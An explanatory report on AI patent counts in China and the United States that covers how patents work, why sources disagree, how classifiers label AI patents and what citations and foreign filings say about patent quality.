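# AI patents in China and the United States: what they show about the AI race, and what follows for safety and governance

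## What an AI patent is and why it is used to compare countries

A patent is a right, granted by a government for a limited time, to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. An AI patent is one that a particular classification method labels as concerning artificial intelligence. Analysts count these patents to judge which country leads in the technology, and by that measure China appears to be far ahead. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%.

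Counting models instead of patents gives a different result. The same survey lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. The research group Epoch AI judges which models are notable, on grounds such as technical advance or citations. Some of the companies behind those models file few or no patent applications. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, reports 27 US applications from OpenAI in 2025, seven from Anthropic and none from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or Elon Musk's xAI. A year earlier, IFI CLAIMS had found a single DeepSeek patent, on a method of constructing training data, according to Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025). Samsung filed more AI applications than any other company in 2025, 2,162 in total, but is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as the main producers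 of that year's notable models.

A country can be far ahead in AI patents but behind in AI models, and a company can build leading models with almost no patents. Part of the reason is what a patent gives its owner and what it requires in return.

### The bargain

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an inventor receives an exclusive right in exchange for disclosing the technical details of the invention to the public. The owner can use, license or sell that right. When it expires, anyone may use the invention commercially. The usual justification is that inventors would otherwise hide what they know, or would not bother to invent things that rivals could copy at once.

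A patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using the invention. It does not entitle the owner to build it, so a company with a patent on a better headset camera may still need a licence from whoever owns the patent on the lens.

### One invention from filing to expiry

Stanford HAI gives three examples of AI patents. The Chinese one is about allocating computing resources across the services in a cluster. Of the two American ones, one is about mapping natural hazards against infrastructure and the other, from Meta, is about virtual-reality headsets. None is about training a general-purpose model. The examples give a sense of how broad the category is, though three hand-picked patents prove little about all 131,121 grants.

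Meta's patent addresses the problem that a person wearing a headset cannot see the room. Cameras on the front can film the room, but they cannot be exactly where the eyes are, so software has to work out what the eyes would have seen, including parts of the background that a nearby object hid from the cameras.

Meta filed a provisional application on 26 January 2022. A provisional application is cheap, and the patent office does not examine it. It lapses unless a full application follows within a year, but it secures an early filing date, which matters because American law now favours the first inventor to file. Filing also left the researchers free to publish. Had they published first, Meta would generally have been unable to patent the invention in Europe. Xiao (2022), a paper for a computer-graphics conference that August, described what it called the first learned passthrough method.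 Meta filed the full application on 3 November 2022.

The US patent office (USPTO) published Meta's application, *Display system with machine learning (ml) based stereoscopic view synthesis* (2023), on 27 July 2023, 18 months and a day after the provisional filing. Patent offices normally publish applications at about 18 months, whether or not an examiner has reached a decision, and until then nobody outside can count them. Counts by publication year therefore lag behind filings. In WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), published inventions in generative AI rise from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025, which WIPO attributes largely to work that began after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Japanese company SoftBank filed nearly 3,000 of these inventions in 2023, and virtually all of them were published only in 2025.

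What the owner can exclude depends on the claims, a set of numbered sentences that define the invention. Claim 1 of Meta's application covers a headset that has all of the following:

- at least one outward-facing colour camera on its front, in the same plane as the wearer's eye;
- a processor;
- a memory with instructions for producing the new view by machine learning, using at least one of depth estimation, image sharpening, forward splatting (moving each pixel to where it would appear from the new viewpoint), disocclusion filtering (filling in the hidden patches) or fusion.

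A product infringes a claim only if it contains every element, so a headset that did the same job without machine learning would not infringe this one. The phrase "at least one of" broadens the claim to cover a headset that uses machine learning only for depth.

Later claims are narrower. Claim 10 specifies a particular depth algorithm. Claim 6 sets the minimum distance between the two cameras at ρ + 2φ·tan(θ/2), where ρ is the distance between the wearer's pupils, φ is how far the cameras sit in front of the eyes, and θ is the angle within which no hidden patches should appear. For pupils 6 cm apart, cameras 9.3 cm forward and an angle of 25 degrees, the minimum is about 10 cm. Applicants add narrower claims so that one may still hold if the broad claim is rejected or invalidated.

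The next step is examination, in which an official compares the claims with the prior art, meaning whatever was already public. The USPTO granted Meta's patent on 18 February 2025, a little over three years after the provisional. The abstract of the granted patent, *Display system with machine learning (ML) based stereoscopic view synthesis* (Xiao, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), describes at least two cameras, whereas the application's abstract described at least one. An abstract does not fix a patent's legal scope, but this is the kind of change one would expect if the claims had narrowed during examination.

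In December 2024 Meta filed a continuation, a further application that draws on the same original disclosure but makes different claims. The USPTO published it as *Near eye display system with machine learning (ml) based stereo view synthesis* (2025), and its main claim centres on filling in the hidden patches. In the first response, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Near Eye Display System with Machine Learning (ML) Based Stereo View Synthesis*, the examiner rejected that claim as obvious. One earlier application described a headset with two colour cameras in front of the eyes, another described filling in regions hidden by the cameras' offset, and the examiner reasoned that a skilled engineer would have combined them. The rejection was not final, and Meta could still amend the claims or argue against it.

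Applications and grants therefore need separate columns. An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is the patent office's decision to issue it. The two are easy to mix up. For example, Stanford HAI lists Meta's patent under the number of the 2023 application but dates it 2025, the year it was granted.

Patent protection generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, according to the law firm Accolade IP, so Meta's patent would last until about November 2042 if the company keeps it in force.

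### What a count counts

Meta is the assignee of the headset patent, meaning it owns the rights, and the inventors are four named people. A table of countries can count patents by the office that granted them, the address of the assignee or the addresses of the inventors, and the totals will differ depending on which it uses.

Nouri, Lanman and colleagues also sought protection for the same invention in Europe, in *Display System with Machine Learning (ML) Based Stereoscopic View Synthesis*. The original application, its continuation and the European filing belong to one patent family, which a careful analyst counts once. Because the family has publications in two jurisdictions, it is also an international patent family. WIPO treats such families as a sign of commercial value, since few applicants pay to file abroad without plans to sell.

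Like Meta's American patent, a Chinese invention patent undergoes full examination and lasts up to 20 years. China also grants utility models, which protect the shape or structure of a product, last ten years and need no full examination. An AI method alone does not qualify for a utility model, but a device that uses such a method may. The United States has no utility models, so a comparison that includes China's mixes two different kinds of right.

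Which patents count as AI also depends on the method. Patent offices sort inventions by technical class, and the class most closely tied to neural networks is G06N. Stanford HAI offers Meta's patent as an example of AI, but the patent's international codes are for stereoscopic displays, optics and computing hardware. A search of international codes for G06N alone would therefore miss it. IFI CLAIMS combines classification codes with a long list of keywords, which finds more AI patents but also includes more marginal ones.

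### Rights that stop at the border

Patent law is territorial. Each country grants its own patents, and owners can enforce them only within that country's jurisdiction, according to WIPO's *Patent law*. If a way of training models is patented only in China, an American company can therefore read the published patent and use the method in the United States without paying the owner. The company would risk infringing the patent only if it made, used or sold the invention in China.

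There is no worldwide patent. The Patent Cooperation Treaty, described in *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* (2026), gives applicants a common way to seek protection in its 159 member states, but national and regional offices still decide whether to grant a patent. Once a Chinese filing is published, it becomes prior art everywhere, so an American examiner can cite it against a later American application. The filing can therefore prevent a foreign rival from getting a patent, but it cannot stop that rival from using the idea outside China.

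Patents are useful for comparing countries, even though each applies only in the territory it was granted for, because their records are detailed and collected worldwide. They include dates, names, addresses and technical codes, and databases such as the European Patent Office's PATSTAT, on which Stanford HAI relies, gather them from around the world. Other evidence is getting scarcer. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI uses the patent figures as a sign of applied innovation but warns that standards vary between countries. That warning usually gets too little attention when the 74% figure is quoted alone.

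### Trade secrets and defensive patents

An inventor can instead keep an invention as a trade secret, which is valuable know-how that the law protects only while its owner keeps it confidential. A trade secret needs no application and has no fixed term, but unlike a patent, it gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

Secrecy protects much of what goes into a leading model better than a patent would. A patent on a training method would disclose the method to every rival, and the developer would struggle to prove that any of them had used it. Anyone can buy a headset and see where its cameras are, but a customer who queries a language model learns little about how it was trained. Copying is easier to detect in visible product features, and WIPO observes that the few patents OpenAI has sought concern such features, including interfaces and text editing,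 rather than the basic design of models.

Stanford HAI notes that when developers withhold code, independent researchers are less able to reproduce results, audit development and check safety claims. More patenting would help only a little, because a patent application describes an invention, generally becomes public about 18 months after filing, and reveals almost nothing about how a particular model behaves.

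Some companies patent defensively, with no plan to sue anyone. If a company holds patents that its rivals might infringe, it can answer a lawsuit with one of its own, which may deter the rivals from suing. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, according to IFI CLAIMS's *IFI Insights* (2026). A company that only wants to stop others from patenting an idea can publish it instead, which creates prior art without the patent fees. Defensive patents count the same in national totals as patents that their owners plan to enforce.

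### Three contests under one name

IFI CLAIMS advises investors to examine patents before betting on which companies might win "the AI race", but the advice does not distinguish between contests with different prizes.

Rivals competing for patents want exclusive rights. They spend on research, the earliest filing generally wins, and the loser may have to buy a licence or design around the claim. AI companies also compete to build the strongest systems, and a company can win that contest without filing any patents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. A larger patent portfolio would do little to address that concern, which is about the speed of research.

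A contest to release first is also different, because a developer can hold back a strong model. Epoch AI's data include a category for models that stay with their developers or a few chosen partners. A developer can also rush out a weaker model to reach customers before a stronger one arrives.

The common worry that AI competition cuts testing short applies most directly to companies racing to release products. It applies less to patenting than the use of the word "race" for both implies. To secure a filing date, an applicant needs a sufficient written description, but not a product on the market. A company seeking patents has good reason to file early, and may even prefer to delay a launch until it has filed.

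## Patent counts: how large China's lead is

Recent tallies put China well ahead of the United States in AI patents but disagree about how far. Stanford HAI's shares for 2024 imply a lead of about six to one. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, the economists Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) find a lead of slightly under four to one for 2023. They built their own method of recognising AI patents and applied it to 7.7 million American and 5.4 million Chinese patents. WIPO tracks generative AI in the most detail and sorts inventions by the inventors' location. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) gives world totals but no figure for China.

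| Source | Year | What it counts | How it defines AI | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Granted families, by office of first grant | Keywords and class codes | 131,121 | 97,990 | 15,920 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023 | Single grants, by office | Text classifier, seven fields | none given | 183,302 | 48,197 |
| WIPO | 2025 | Published families, by inventor location | Generative AI only | 37,808 | over 43,000 in 2024 and 2025 together | over 4,380 |
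| WIPO | 2025 | Published families | All AI | over 435,000 | none given | none given |
| IFI CLAIMS | 2025 | Grants | Keywords and class codes | 107,279 | none given | none given |
| IFI CLAIMS | 2025 | Applications | Keywords and class codes | 209,518 | none given | none given |

Stanford HAI gives two figures for American patents, 15,290 in the text and 15,920 in a chart, apparently because two digits were swapped. The chart's figure is consistent with the American share that Stanford HAI reports, 12.06% of the chart's total, and with the rate of 4.68 patents per 100,000 Americans in another chart. China's rate is 6.95, so its lead per person is only about 1.5 to one. South Korea's rate is higher than both, at 14.31.

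The lead is also recent. In 2015 the United States had 42.8% of the world's AI patent grants by Stanford HAI's count, its highest share of the past decade. Fang and colleagues find that China's patent office (CNIPA) overtook the USPTO in yearly AI grants in 2020. They count nearly equal totals for 2010 to 2023, with 659,504 American grants and 651,629 Chinese ones, although China was granting far more each year by the end of that period.

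### Why the world totals disagree

The rows of the table do not form a time series. IFI CLAIMS reports that AI patent grants grew by 83% over three years, and Stanford HAI reports growth of 8.2% over one. But IFI CLAIMS's total for 2025 (107,279) is 18% lower than Stanford HAI's for 2024 (131,121), so reading one after the other would wrongly suggest a decline. Fang and colleagues count 231,499 grants in 2023 at two offices alone, nearly twice the worldwide total that Stanford HAI's figures imply for that year.

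The gap between WIPO's and IFI CLAIMS's counts is odder, because WIPO's analysis draws on IFI CLAIMS's data. WIPO counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, while IFI CLAIMS counts 209,518 applications. One family can contain several applications, so the count of applications should be larger. Dates may explain some of the gap. IFI CLAIMS describes its applications as filed in 2025, and many applications filed that year would still have been secret when it published its report in July 2026. Differences in how the two organizations define AI and generative AI probably explain more. Generative AI makes up 8.7% of WIPO's AI total but 23% of IFI CLAIMS's, so IFI CLAIMS's count for generative AI is over a quarter larger than WIPO's, even though its AI total is about half the size.

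Neither the USPTO nor CNIPA has a category for AI patents, so there is no official definition. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) proposes a combination of patent classes and keywords that analysts can update as the vocabulary changes. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* evaluates widely used methods and finds that they perform poorly.

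People also sometimes misquote patent figures. IFI CLAIMS reports that generative AI accounts for 16% of American AI patent applications and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for 15%. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) presents these percentages as worldwide shares, but IFI CLAIMS's worldwide figures are 23% and 9%.

### Four to one or six to one

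The two ratios differ partly because they cover different years. According to the data site Voronoi, the previous edition of Stanford HAI's survey put China's share of AI patents in 2023 at about 70% and the United States' share at 14%, a ratio of five to one. Fang and colleagues find a ratio of 3.8 to one for the same year. If Stanford HAI did not change its method between editions, the difference in years explains about half of the gap between 3.8 and 6.2.

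The rest must come from what each source counts. Stanford HAI counts a patent family once and assigns it to the office that granted it first. Fang and colleagues count every grant at the office that issued it. If Samsung patents an invention in South Korea and a year later in the United States, Stanford HAI records one South Korean patent, while Fang and colleagues record an American one. If the USPTO grants the continuation of Meta's headset patent, Fang and colleagues' method would count two American patents and Stanford HAI's would count one.

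Both differences matter less for China. According to WIPO, Chinese applicants file most of their patents only at home, so a typical Chinese invention yields one patent and counts once under either rule. Counting families therefore probably removes a larger share of American patents than of Chinese ones, which raises the ratio of Chinese to American patents. No source measures the size of this effect, but the available counts are consistent with it. For 2023, Stanford HAI's totals and the shares quoted by Voronoi imply roughly 17,000 American and 85,000 Chinese patents. Fang and colleagues find 2.8 times that many American patents and 2.2 times that many Chinese ones, though their broader definition of AI may also explain some of the difference.

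Neither method shows where the inventions were made. The USPTO granted 323,272 patents across all fields in 2025, according to IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*. Japanese companies received 42,971 of these, Chinese companies 30,913 and South Korean companies 26,147, according to Quartz's *U.S. patent grants were down in 2025 after a record 2024*. Together that is 31% of the total. Foreign companies also rank high in AI, with Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba among the ten organisations with the most American AI patents in Fang and colleagues' ranking. The top ten in their ranking for Chinese AI patents are all Chinese. Counting only patents by American inventors would therefore give a US total well below the number of US grants, and China's lead would look larger.

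WIPO does sort by inventor, though only for generative AI. On that measure, China had about six times as many patent families as the United States in 2025. WIPO gives no Chinese figure for that year alone, but we can estimate a range from its other figures. The whole world published 18,862 generative AI families in 2024, so at least 24,000 of the 43,000 Chinese families must date from 2025, which is five and a half times the American total. Subtracting the American and Japanese families from the 2025 world total leaves fewer than 30,000, which is just under seven times the American total. This upper limit is approximate because some families have inventors in several countries.

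### How a classifier labels patents

There are millions of patents, too many to read by hand, so researchers train a program to label them. The best-known dataset made this way is the USPTO's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, first released in 2021. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 15.4 million American patents and published applications.

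The USPTO researchers divided AI into eight fields: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, speech, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which imitates natural selection. To collect training examples for each field, they searched four patent classification systems and kept only documents that all four searches returned. These "seed" documents are very likely to belong to the field. For contrast, they drew "anti-seed" documents at random from patents that had no citation or family links to the seeds and were generally in different technical classes.

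A model then learns to tell the two groups apart, mainly from the wording of abstracts and claims. It gives each new patent a score between 0 and 1 for each field. A patent counts as AI if any of its scores is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

Fang and colleagues reused these examples with a newer model, PatentSBERTa, which its developers had already trained on a large amount of patent text. It converts a patent's abstract and claims into a list of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small added network turns that list into a probability. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. They dropped evolutionary computation, where they had only 160 examples and the model missed every positive case in the test.

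The fields are broad. Planning and control is the largest in both countries, and Fang and colleagues illustrate it with a patent on a controller that uses "fuzzy" rules to set the power of a processor's cooling device. These rules work with degrees of hot and cold instead of exact cut-offs. Few people who read that China leads in AI patents would think of a cooling controller.

The count also depends on the threshold. Pairolero and colleagues publish the raw scores so that users can set their own threshold, and show that a higher one brings the new version's total close to the old one's. Even with the same definition, the two versions label many documents differently. Of the documents that at least one version labels as machine learning, 70% have that label in only one. In AI hardware alone, the versions differ on 809,066 documents.

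### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier performs. Precision is the share of flagged patents that concern AI, and recall is the share of all AI patents that the classifier flags. If 100 of 1,000 patents concern AI and a classifier flags 80 patents, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100).

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 patents labeled correctly, is 94% in this example. Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure when AI patents are a small minority, because a classifier that flagged no patents as AI would still score 90% here.

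A national total is accurate only if the two kinds of error cancel out. The number of flagged patents equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so 100 real AI patents produce a count of 100 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 80. The count is 20% too low because the classifier misses more real AI patents than it flags wrongly.

Fang and colleagues report a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5% for the original USPTO model, against 97.0% and 91.3% for their own. The USPTO figures come from a test on 368 documents that patent examiners had labelled by hand. They are consistent with the model flagging 37 documents, of which 15 concerned AI, when 40 in the whole set did. Most of the documents it flagged were therefore wrong, yet its total was only 7.5% too low. A bad classifier can produce a roughly correct count by luck, but it would still be a poor guide to which companies hold the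 patents, and its count might be less accurate for another country or decade.

The new classifier flagged 463 of its 2,465 test documents. It was right about 449 of them, out of 492 it should have flagged. This is a much better result, but the test was easier. Fang and colleagues tested on seed and anti-seed documents, which the USPTO researchers had chosen because the two sets were far apart. The examiners' 368 documents came from outside those sets and included the harder cases in between. Pairolero and colleagues themselves note that the original examples contain little material near the boundary between AI and everything else.

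The labels used to score the classifier also contain errors. When the USPTO researchers checked samples of the seed and anti-seed documents by hand, they found that about 92% were labeled correctly. A score of 97% against those labels does not establish that the classifier is right 97% of the time.

The original USPTO model is also no longer the current one. For the 2023 update, Pairolero and colleagues switched to a newer language model, BERT for Patents, and added 1,147 borderline documents that graduate students had labelled. In a sample they reviewed of documents on which the old and new versions disagreed, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. These scores cover only disagreements, so they cannot be compared with Fang and colleagues' 97% either. A fair comparison would run all the classifiers on the same set of difficult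 patents, labelled by people who had not seen the classifiers' results.

Fang and colleagues have better evidence for their classifier than their headline scores. They compared the American patents that only their classifier labelled as AI with those that only the USPTO's did. In every field, the patents that only theirs labelled were more closely linked by citations to the patents on which both agreed. They also shared more vocabulary with the agreed patents in every field except language processing. This suggests that the new classifier is more often right when the two disagree.

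### Does it work on Chinese patents?

The classifier was trained only on American examples. To apply it to Chinese patents, Fang and colleagues used the standardised English abstracts and claims in the patent records, then ran two checks.

The first used citations. Fang and colleagues calculated how often Chinese patents cited American patents relative to chance, both for the Chinese patents their classifier had labelled as AI and for the rest. For example, if American AI patents make up 10% of the patents a group could cite but receive 30% of its citations, the group cites them three times as often as chance would predict. The AI group cited American AI patents far more than the rest did, several times more in language processing, machine learning and speech, and cited other American patents less.

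The second check compared vocabulary, giving little weight to words common in American patents outside AI, such as legal boilerplate, and more to distinctive ones. Chinese patents with the AI label were again much closer to American AI patents than other Chinese patents were.

Both checks show that the classifier picks up a real signal in the Chinese records, but not how many of the 183,302 labels are correct. A group of patents could cite American AI patents more than average even if a quarter of the group had nothing to do with AI. The vocabulary check is also partly circular, since the classifier chose the patents by their wording. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on Chinese patents would require a sample that people had read and labelled by hand, and Fang and colleagues report none.

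If precision on Chinese patents were 80% instead of 97%, with everything else unchanged, China's lead in 2023 would fall from 3.8 to 1 to about 3.1 to 1. Precision would have to be far lower than 80% for the lead to disappear.

### A lead in patents of every kind

China grants more patents than the United States in almost every field. By Fang and colleagues' count, CNIPA granted 895,488 invention patents in all fields in 2023 and the USPTO granted 227,499, a ratio of 3.9 to one. AI patents made up 20.5% of the Chinese total and 21.2% of the American total. China's grants were therefore no more concentrated in AI than American ones, and its lead in AI patents was very slightly smaller than its lead in patents overall.

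This is probably the most useful correction to the headline figures. Explaining why China had 3.8 times as many AI patents in 2023 mostly requires explaining why it has so many patents overall, and subsidies are part of the answer.

AI did become a much bigger part of Chinese patenting, however. In 2014 it accounted for 3% of Chinese grants and 15% of American ones. By 2023 the Chinese share had risen almost sevenfold, while the American share had risen by less than 50%. China's large patent total explains the size of its lead in 2023, but China would not have been ahead if its inventors had not also turned towards AI.

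The American total in this comparison may be too low. Fang and colleagues count 227,499 patents for 2023, far fewer than the 323,272 that IFI CLAIMS counts for 2025. They describe a decline in American patenting since 2020, but a database with recent patents missing would show the same pattern. If AI's share of the larger total were also 21.2%, the USPTO would have granted about 68,500 AI patents, and China's lead would be 2.7 to one. This estimate is rough because it mixes two years and perhaps two definitions of a patent. The finding about shares is more reliable, since it holds as long as any missing patents are a typical mix of AI and other patents.

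IFI CLAIMS does report a real decline in American AI grants, but a small one, of about 7% between 2023 and 2025.

### Which kinds of AI

The two countries patent much the same kinds of AI. Planning, vision and hardware are the largest fields in both, and 46% of AI patents in the United States and 49% in China fall into more than one field. Stanford HAI also finds the same computing and data-processing classes at the top of both countries' portfolios. Denmark's AI patents, by contrast, lean towards wind power.

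Language processing is the main exception, and it matters more than its size suggests because chatbots and most other well-known AI products depend on it. American grants in this field rose steadily for two decades, reached 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately. Chinese grants grew little before 2020 and quickly afterwards. The two countries also diverged in vision, but later, as Chinese grants climbed from 2022 while American ones stayed roughly level. Fang and colleagues suggest that industrial demand or government support may explain the rise in vision, but they test neither.

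They also conclude that the United States keeps a clear advantage in language processing, but their data are weak evidence of a current advantage. The data end in 2023, and a grant usually follows an application by years, so they contain very little work that began after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

According to WIPO's newer figures, the number of patent families worldwide on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, grew from 881 in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025. They overtook families on generative adversarial networks, an older technique that trains two networks against each other, mostly to produce images. WIPO does not divide the language-model families by country. But Chinese inventors account for about three quarters of all generative AI families published in 2024 and 2025, and language models are now the largest type, so China very likely leads in language-model patents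 too.

### How one company moved Japan up the ranking

Japan has overtaken South Korea to take third place in WIPO's ranking of inventor locations for generative AI. Its yearly total rose from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, growing by an average of 210% a year, by far the fastest rate among the leading countries. This increase may not mean that Japanese AI research has taken off.

Almost all of the increase came from SoftBank, the telecommunications and investment group whose nearly 3,000 applications from 2023 became public in 2025. Without them, Japan would have had about 860 families that year and a growth rate of about 47%, slower than the world's 64%. SoftBank accounted for about 8% of generative AI families published worldwide in 2025. It had hardly any before and is now the largest owner, ahead of the Chinese internet company Tencent.

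WIPO connects the filings to SoftBank's wider move into AI, which includes data centres, a large investment in OpenAI and the Japanese language model Sarashina. But SoftBank is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as the main producers of notable models in 2025.

No single company has that much influence on China's total. The most active Chinese filer in 2024 and 2025 was State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, with 853 generative AI patent families, or about 2% of the Chinese total. Removing it would not change China's position. Individual companies can affect the ranking of smaller countries much more, so it is worth checking which companies account for a jump like Japan's before treating it as a national trend.

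## Patent quality: citations, foreign filings and market value

A count gives every patent the same weight, so a new controller for a cooling device adds as much to a national total as a new way of training models. Economists judge a patent's value by how often later patents cite it, whether its owner pays for protection abroad, and how investors react when a company receives it. American AI patents are cited more often than Chinese ones, though the usual figures overstate the gap. Foreign filings reveal little about how the two countries compare, and share prices suggest that at least some Chinese AI patents are commercially valuable.

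### What a citation records

When a patent refers to an earlier one, the earlier patent gains a forward citation. Applicants add some of these references and examiners add others. The examiner who rejected Meta's continuation, for example, relied on two earlier applications. If the USPTO grants the continuation, both will gain a citation, even if Meta's engineers had never seen either. A citation therefore shows that two inventions are closely related, but only sometimes that one led to the other. Analysts still treat citations as a sign of influence, because a patent that many later applicants have to mention probably covers something important.

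Stanford HAI gives two citation figures for AI patents granted since 2010:

| Origin of the patent | Share of all citations to AI patents | Share still uncited after ten years (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.9% | 19% |
| China | 29.8% | 44% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 32% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 42% |
| Europe | 4.2% | 35% |
| Rest of the world | 2.5% | 44% |

Fang and colleagues count almost equal numbers of AI patents granted by the American and Chinese patent offices between 2010 and 2023. On that basis, Stanford HAI's citation shares imply that an American AI patent receives about 1.7 times as many citations as a Chinese one. Stanford HAI contrasts the American share of citations with the American share of patents, 12.1%. Together with the Chinese shares, these figures would imply a ratio of nearly 11 to one. But the citations are to patents from 15 years, while the 12.1% is for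 2024 alone, when the American share was far below its earlier level.

The real ratio is probably somewhat higher, because Stanford HAI counts patent families, which reduces the American total more than the Chinese one. If the difference between the two counts in 2023 held for the whole period, an American family would receive about 2.2 times as many citations as a Chinese one. This estimate is rough, but much closer to the truth than 11.

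### Young patents and the uncited share

Patents also take time to be cited. Most AI patents that are cited at all get their first citation within two or three years. Chinese patents are younger on average, so many had little time to be cited before the data ended. Of the AI patents that Fang and colleagues count for 2010 to 2023, 28% of the Chinese ones date from 2023 alone, compared with 7% of the American ones.

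Stanford HAI allows for this by calculating its uncited shares with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. Here, a patent "survives" until it is first cited. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, the estimated share still uncited at time *t* is the product of (1 − d/n) over every earlier point at which a patent was first cited. At each point, d is the number of patents first cited then, and n is the number that were still uncited and old enough to observe.

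Suppose 20 of 100 patents receive their first citation in year one, leaving 80% uncited. Of the other 80, 40 are too new to have a second year of data, so the year-two calculation leaves them out. If 10 of the remaining 40 receive a first citation in year two, 75% of that group is still uncited, and the estimated share of all patents uncited after two years is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The method assumes the 40 newer patents will be cited at the same rate as the older ones, rather than counting them as uncited.

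That assumption matters a lot for China because only patents published by about 2014, when AI made up 3% of Chinese grants, have a full ten years of history. The later part of the Chinese curve is based on this small, early group, and the huge number of patents granted since could turn out better or worse.

*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) suggests that Chinese AI patents receive few citations because they are relatively new. This is a good explanation for a low total but a weaker one for the 44%, since the estimator already adjusts for age. South Korea's uncited share is almost the same as China's, yet few people consider South Korean patents low quality. The United States is the outlier, partly because of how its patent system handles citations.

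### Home bias and the duty to cite

Patents in every country mostly cite patents from the same country. This home bias may arise because inventors know local work better, companies build on their own earlier patents, and examiners find documents in their own language more easily.

Patent offices also differ in how much they require applicants and examiners to cite. According to Roberge (2026), in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, the USPTO asks both applicants and examiners to report all relevant prior art. The European Patent Office requires only its examiners to cite, and only the most relevant documents. The resulting databases contain 267 million American citations and 14 million European ones. Roberge's comparison does not include CNIPA, so it leaves open how much American and Chinese practice differ.

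Home bias and long reference lists together inflate a country's citation share. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each grant 100 equally good patents, and each directs 80% of its citations to its own earlier patents and the rest to the other country's. Each patent in A cites 20 others, while each patent in B cites five. A's patents therefore make 2,000 citations, 1,600 to A and 400 to B. B's patents make 500, with 400 to B and 100 to A. A receives 1,700 of the 2,500 citations, or 68%, even though its patents are no better than B's.

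Roberge corrects for this by dividing each citation by the total number of families cited by the same patent family. In the example, each of A's citations would count as 1/20 and each of B's as 1/5, so both countries would have a weighted total of 100.

The United States still leads in highly cited AI patents after the correction, but its lead has shrunk. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, applied Roberge's method to the most-cited 1% of AI patent families. On its index, a country scores 1 if 1% of its families are in that group. American inventors scored 2.74 for families granted in 2010 and 1.73 for those granted in 2021. China's score changed little, while the scores of Japan and the European Union rose.

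NCSES waits at least three years before scoring a patent, so its results do not cover the most recent part of China's boom. The index's maximum possible score also falls as a country's share of patents grows. The world average is 1, so a country with half of all AI patents could not score above 2 even if it owned every patent in the top 1%. American inventors have a much smaller share, so their maximum is higher. Roberge cautions that no standard method yet controls for every difference between patent offices.

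Ranking companies by citations can produce even stranger results. NCSES ranks organisations by the share of their 2021 US patents, across all fields, that are among the most-cited 1%. Narrative Science, which made software for turning data into written reports, is near the top, with all 15 of its patents in that group. Google, IBM and Microsoft are not in the top 20. Some of these scores may be high because a small company with a cluster of closely related patents can cite its own work repeatedly.

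### Filing abroad

Filing a patent in another country means paying for more fees, more lawyers and often a translator. A foreign filing is therefore a costly signal, meaning evidence that is credible because it would be expensive to fake. It also has an advantage over citations because it reflects the owner's judgement of the patent's value and does not depend on how later applicants write their reference lists.

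By this measure, few generative AI patents look valuable. WIPO counts 3,297 international patent families among the 37,808 published in 2025, or about 9%, down from about 14% in 2023, when there were 1,931. The number of international families rose by 71% in those two years, but the total number of families grew much faster.

WIPO does not give the international share for each country, but its other figures set an upper limit for China. At least 24,000 of the generative AI families published in 2025 had Chinese inventors, so even if every international family were Chinese, no more than 14% of Chinese families would be international. The actual share must be well below that, since American, Japanese, South Korean and German companies also file abroad. The same calculation gives a maximum of 75% for the United States, which is too high to be useful.

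Applicants usually file at home first and add other countries later, so single-country filing doesn't show that more than 86% of Chinese inventions are poor. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, applicants can generally wait 30 months from the first filing before applying to each national office. A Chinese invention filed in January 2024 would appear in the records around July 2025, but its owner could wait until July 2026 to decide whether to apply in the United States. WIPO expects some of the recent single-country families to become international as they age.

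A large home market also makes foreign filing a weaker sign of an invention's total value, because filing reflects what the invention is worth abroad. Suppose an American patent costs $20,000. A Chinese company has one invention worth $1 million in China and $10,000 in the United States, and another worth $50,000 in each country. It would seek an American patent only for the second, though the first is worth about ten times as much in total. Many Chinese AI inventors sell mainly at home, and *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* also gives this as a reason for their few foreign filings.

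Home market size explains less of the gap in foreign filings between the United States and China than people sometimes assume, because American companies have a large home market too. It matters more in comparisons with a country like Switzerland, where a company that patented only at home would protect very little of its business.

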